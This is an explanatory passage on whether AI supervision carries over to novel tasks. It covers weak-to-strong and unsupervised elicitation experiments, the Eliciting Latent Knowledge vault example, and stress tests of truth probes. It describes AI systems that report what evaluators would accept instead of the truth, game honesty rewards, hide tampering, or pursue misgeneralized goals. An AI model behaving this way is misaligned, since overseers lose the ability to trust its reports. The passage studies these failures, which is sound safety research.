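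### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on IMDb film reviews. The student was a linear classifier that took embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model already trained to represent the meaning of sentences. To find unlabelled neighbours, they used a paraphrasing model and blocked the words "incredible" and "horrible". The errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

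| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error on labelled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound for labelled reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |
| Bound for unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. A companion bound for labelled reviews predicted this difference. On unlabelled reviews, both positive and negative, the student did much better than guessing.

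These bounds rely on an estimate of $c$, and the true value could be lower. Finding the set of mistakes with the worst expansion is computationally infeasible, so Lang and colleagues trained students on many random samples and used the smallest value they found. They also needed the correct labels to measure $c$, because the calculation depends on which reviews the supervisor got right and which the student got wrong. Nobody could measure $c$ this way for a task that no one can answer.

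### Can the model supply its own neighbours?

The theorem allows any definition of a neighbour, including closeness in a model's internal representation. A strong model might place a novel task near answered ones even if no person would notice the similarity, as the materials models did with compounds of elements missing from their training data. But such neighbours help only if they have the same correct answer. The proof about 51 whole numbers and its false version about 50 do not, so a student that treated them alike would be wrong about one of them.

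The best evidence that a model's own concepts can take the place of a supervisor comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method uses no labels from outside. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together according to the model, and then trains the model on them. The score of a set of labels is

$$w\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})\;-\;\text{number of contradictions},$$

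where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its proposed label and $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. The second term counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct. Without it, calling every claim true would score well.

One test used a task that people do poorly. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, as often as one trained on the correct labels.

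The method fails if the model has no suitable concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The model's accuracy was no better than chance. The method might also fail for a standard that nobody has yet formulated.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth, since popular misconceptions can be coherent enough for a model to predict each one from the others. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on its own labels did about as well as one trained on correct labels, so it wasn't just repeating popular errors. However, people had already identified those misconceptions, and the training text probably contained many corrections of them, but it would contain none for an error that everybody still makes.

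In all these tests, someone could confirm the result. For example, the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could count the correct guesses. If a model labelled a thousand open conjectures true or false, researchers couldn't count the correct labels without proofs or disproofs, even if the labels were perfectly coherent.

### Two rules that agree on the training answers

A model might not report the answer to a novel task even if its representation contains that answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difficulty with an imaginary vault, where an AI system runs the machinery to protect a diamond. The system's *predictor* forecasts what the security camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some might leave a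 fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The video would still look fine, but the predictor must in some form represent the tampering to predict the video correctly.

The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter* that has access to the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But people can supply reliable training answers only for simple plans, and at least two different rules fit those answers.

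| Situation | Camera shows | "Report what is true" | "Report what the evaluator would accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations occur in training, so both rules answer every training question correctly. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that reports the truth a *direct translator*, because it translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. The LessWrong post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that these are two of many rules that fit the training data, since a reporter could reason from the video in ways that resemble neither.

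Even a direct translator can report only what the predictor represents, which may be wrong. On the colouring problem, it might faithfully report a mistaken answer or have nothing to report.

**Does training favour the truth?** The main argument that it does is that the reporter could fit its training data most easily by reading off the answer, since the predictor already represents what is going on. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, so training that favours simple rules might not produce one.

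The reply is that a model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts move away from human ones. Beyond some point, imitating a person would be simpler than translating. But a larger predictor also has more for the translator to reuse, so translation might stay simple compared with the predictor. Which effect is stronger depends on how real networks store what they have learned, and we can't work that out from a general preference for simplicity.

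The strongest reason to think training favours pleasing the evaluators is that they make mistakes. If they mark 20 of 1,000 training questions wrongly, a reporter that always tells the truth matches 98% of their marks, while one that predicts the evaluators perfectly matches all of them. Training that reduces the error far enough would select the second reporter. Christiano and colleagues accept this but set it aside for most of their analysis, because the problem remains even if evaluators never make mistakes.

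A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)* argues that imperfect rewards need not produce a model that exploits them. Rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded answers. If those computations were honest, a few wrongly graded answers need not replace them with computations that model the evaluator. This shows that the outcome depends on what the network did early in training, but not that honest computations come first.

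Weak-to-strong experiments give the objection some support, since students that outperform their supervisors can't be predicting their supervisors' labels exactly. But the supervisors were small models, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a future model may find human errors much easier to imitate because its training text is full of human reasoning.

Attempts to make training favor truthful reporters have run into counterexamples. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so one proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would earn this reward without being truthful. It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers vary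 with the internal state but carry no information about the diamond.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, a system receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and developers train it to answer questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't reward answers about it for being correct, only for agreeing with what they observe. A system that simulates this evaluation can earn as much reward as an honest one.

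The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't make dishonesty likely, and Friedl and colleagues also show that correct feedback can reward honest answers under some conditions. The theorem shows that more than one rule fits the feedback. As with the sine and its Taylor polynomial, the learner's inductive bias may happen to favour the right rule, though nobody has shown that it does.

The theorem also allows for methods that examine more than behaviour. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, look for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its written answer is false. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on those activations, turns the pattern into an answer. But a probe trained on questions that people can answer could learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true.

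### Goal misgeneralization

On novel tasks, a system that learned to please its evaluators would still understand the question, plan and write persuasively, but it would use these skills for an unintended purpose. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. By contrast, the small networks on parabolas and the weather models on strong cyclones lost the ability itself outside their training data.

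Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over the obstacles skillfully.

Friedl and colleagues imagine a system that answers questions about the weather, and whose wind gauge jams and always reads zero. A system that had learned to report the weather would estimate the wind from the other measurements once it learned of the fault, while one that had learned to report the gauge's reading would keep answering "no wind". Both would have performed equally well until the gauge jammed.

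Ordinary tests of ability don't catch this kind of failure. In CoinRun, anyone can see where the coin is, and so can tell when the agent is pursuing something else. When no one can evaluate a proof or design, an answer skilfully written to win approval looks like one written to be correct, and greater skill makes the two harder to tell apart.

### Unfamiliar data and several supervisors

These arguments don't show how often supervision carries over in practice. Jeon and colleagues tested part of this question by having supervisors label data unlike their training data. AlexNet was again the supervisor, and the student was a vision model pre-trained without labels.

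RAVEN is a method meant to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training. It uses several supervisors, which in the main experiment differ only in their random seeds. The student first trains on the examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one while learning the task.

| Pictures | Supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of three, with RAVEN | Student trained on correct labels |
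|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

With a single supervisor, the student recovered about 61% of the performance gap on ordinary photographs. On the three unfamiliar datasets it recovered about 2% on average, and RAVEN raised this to about 16%, which still left most of the gap. Jeon and colleagues describe RAVEN's advantage over the best alternative as 55%, but that is a relative improvement in the gap recovered.

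The results were better for some kinds of text. In one test, a small language model learned to rate product reviews and then labelled reviews by unfamiliar customers. One larger student trained on those labels recovered 30% of the gap with ordinary training and 86% with RAVEN. When a small model trained on Indian medical exam questions labelled American ones, the largest student recovered only 17.5% with ordinary training and 19% with RAVEN. In a test closer to the training of assistants, the supervisors learned which responses people find more helpful and then judged which were more harmless. Ordinary training recovered 22% of the gap in that test, and RAVEN recovered 59%.

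RAVEN's student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it was trained without ground-truth labels. This is encouraging for anyone who must choose between human experts without knowing which is right. The method can't correct an error that all the supervisors share, though, and experts may well share one on a question beyond human knowledge. Like the original experiment, this one also tests such questions only indirectly, because people knew the answers and pre-training may have made the pictures familiar to the student.

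### Labels that lose their meaning

A supervisor's labels can also become less informative as conditions change. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* calls this *supervision drift* and studies it in experiments that reduce the activity of genes in human cells. Nobody directly measured how well each attempt worked, so the researchers used the change in gene activity between day 2 and day 7 as a substitute label throughout.

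A linear model that predicted this label from day-2 measurements had an R² of 0.36 on the same kind of cell. A model trained on a different kind of cell scored 0.33. The first model's score fell to −0.15 when it was given day-7 measurements instead. The rank correlation between gene activity and the label was −0.47 on day 2 but almost exactly zero on day 7.

Part of the early success may be an artifact of the label, which subtracts the same day-2 activity that the model receives as input. When the researchers repeated the test with labels computed from a separate set of gene transcripts, the score on familiar cells dropped from 0.36 to 0.05, and transfer to another kind of cell also failed, at −0.23. They see the same overall pattern in these results, but the contrast between good transfer across cells and bad transfer across time has disappeared. The results still suggest that a model can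 predict a substitute label well in one setting for reasons that don't apply in the next.

As in a truly novel task, the correct answers in this study are unknown, so its scores measure only agreement with the substitute label. A model that perfectly predicted the real effect on each gene might have scored badly, and nobody could have known that its predictions were right.

### Stress tests of easy-to-hard training

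Canavan and colleagues ran the tests that come closest to the choice between truth and what an evaluator would accept. They compared ways of getting pre-trained language models, with no training as assistants, to classify statements as true or false. Some methods used no labels. Others trained a probe on an easy task with known answers, judging whether one number is larger than another, and then applied it to harder tasks.

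In the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. When the researchers changed the prompt so that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seemed to follow whichever feature stood out most in the model's representation, and the character's approval stood out more than punctuation or tense.

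The result was starker for political statements, which had one label for factual accuracy and another, unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better. A method that looks for a concept inside a model can therefore find the wrong one even when no evaluator has rewarded the model for that error.

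Another test of rare dangers involved telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were safe. Most methods did poorly, but the probe trained on comparing numbers was the exception. Using the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a random pair of one safe and one malicious sequence correctly 87% of the time, compared with only 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The 87% result shows supervision carrying over from an easy task to a very different one, and the difference between the models fits the idea that a stronger model's representation supplies the missing connections.

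In the last test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. Some methods ranked the solutions well, but all of them were nearly as confident about the opinions as about the solutions. This may be the most worrying failure for novel tasks, because a user would want to know which questions the model can answer at all.

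Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining many probes and mixing the easy labels with label-free training. Each helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They didn't test weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so current assistants might do better. Because people can do these tasks, the researchers could tell when a probe had found political leaning instead of accuracy. They point out that a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways no human would notice could have the same fault, which might stay hidden until the method failed catastrophically.
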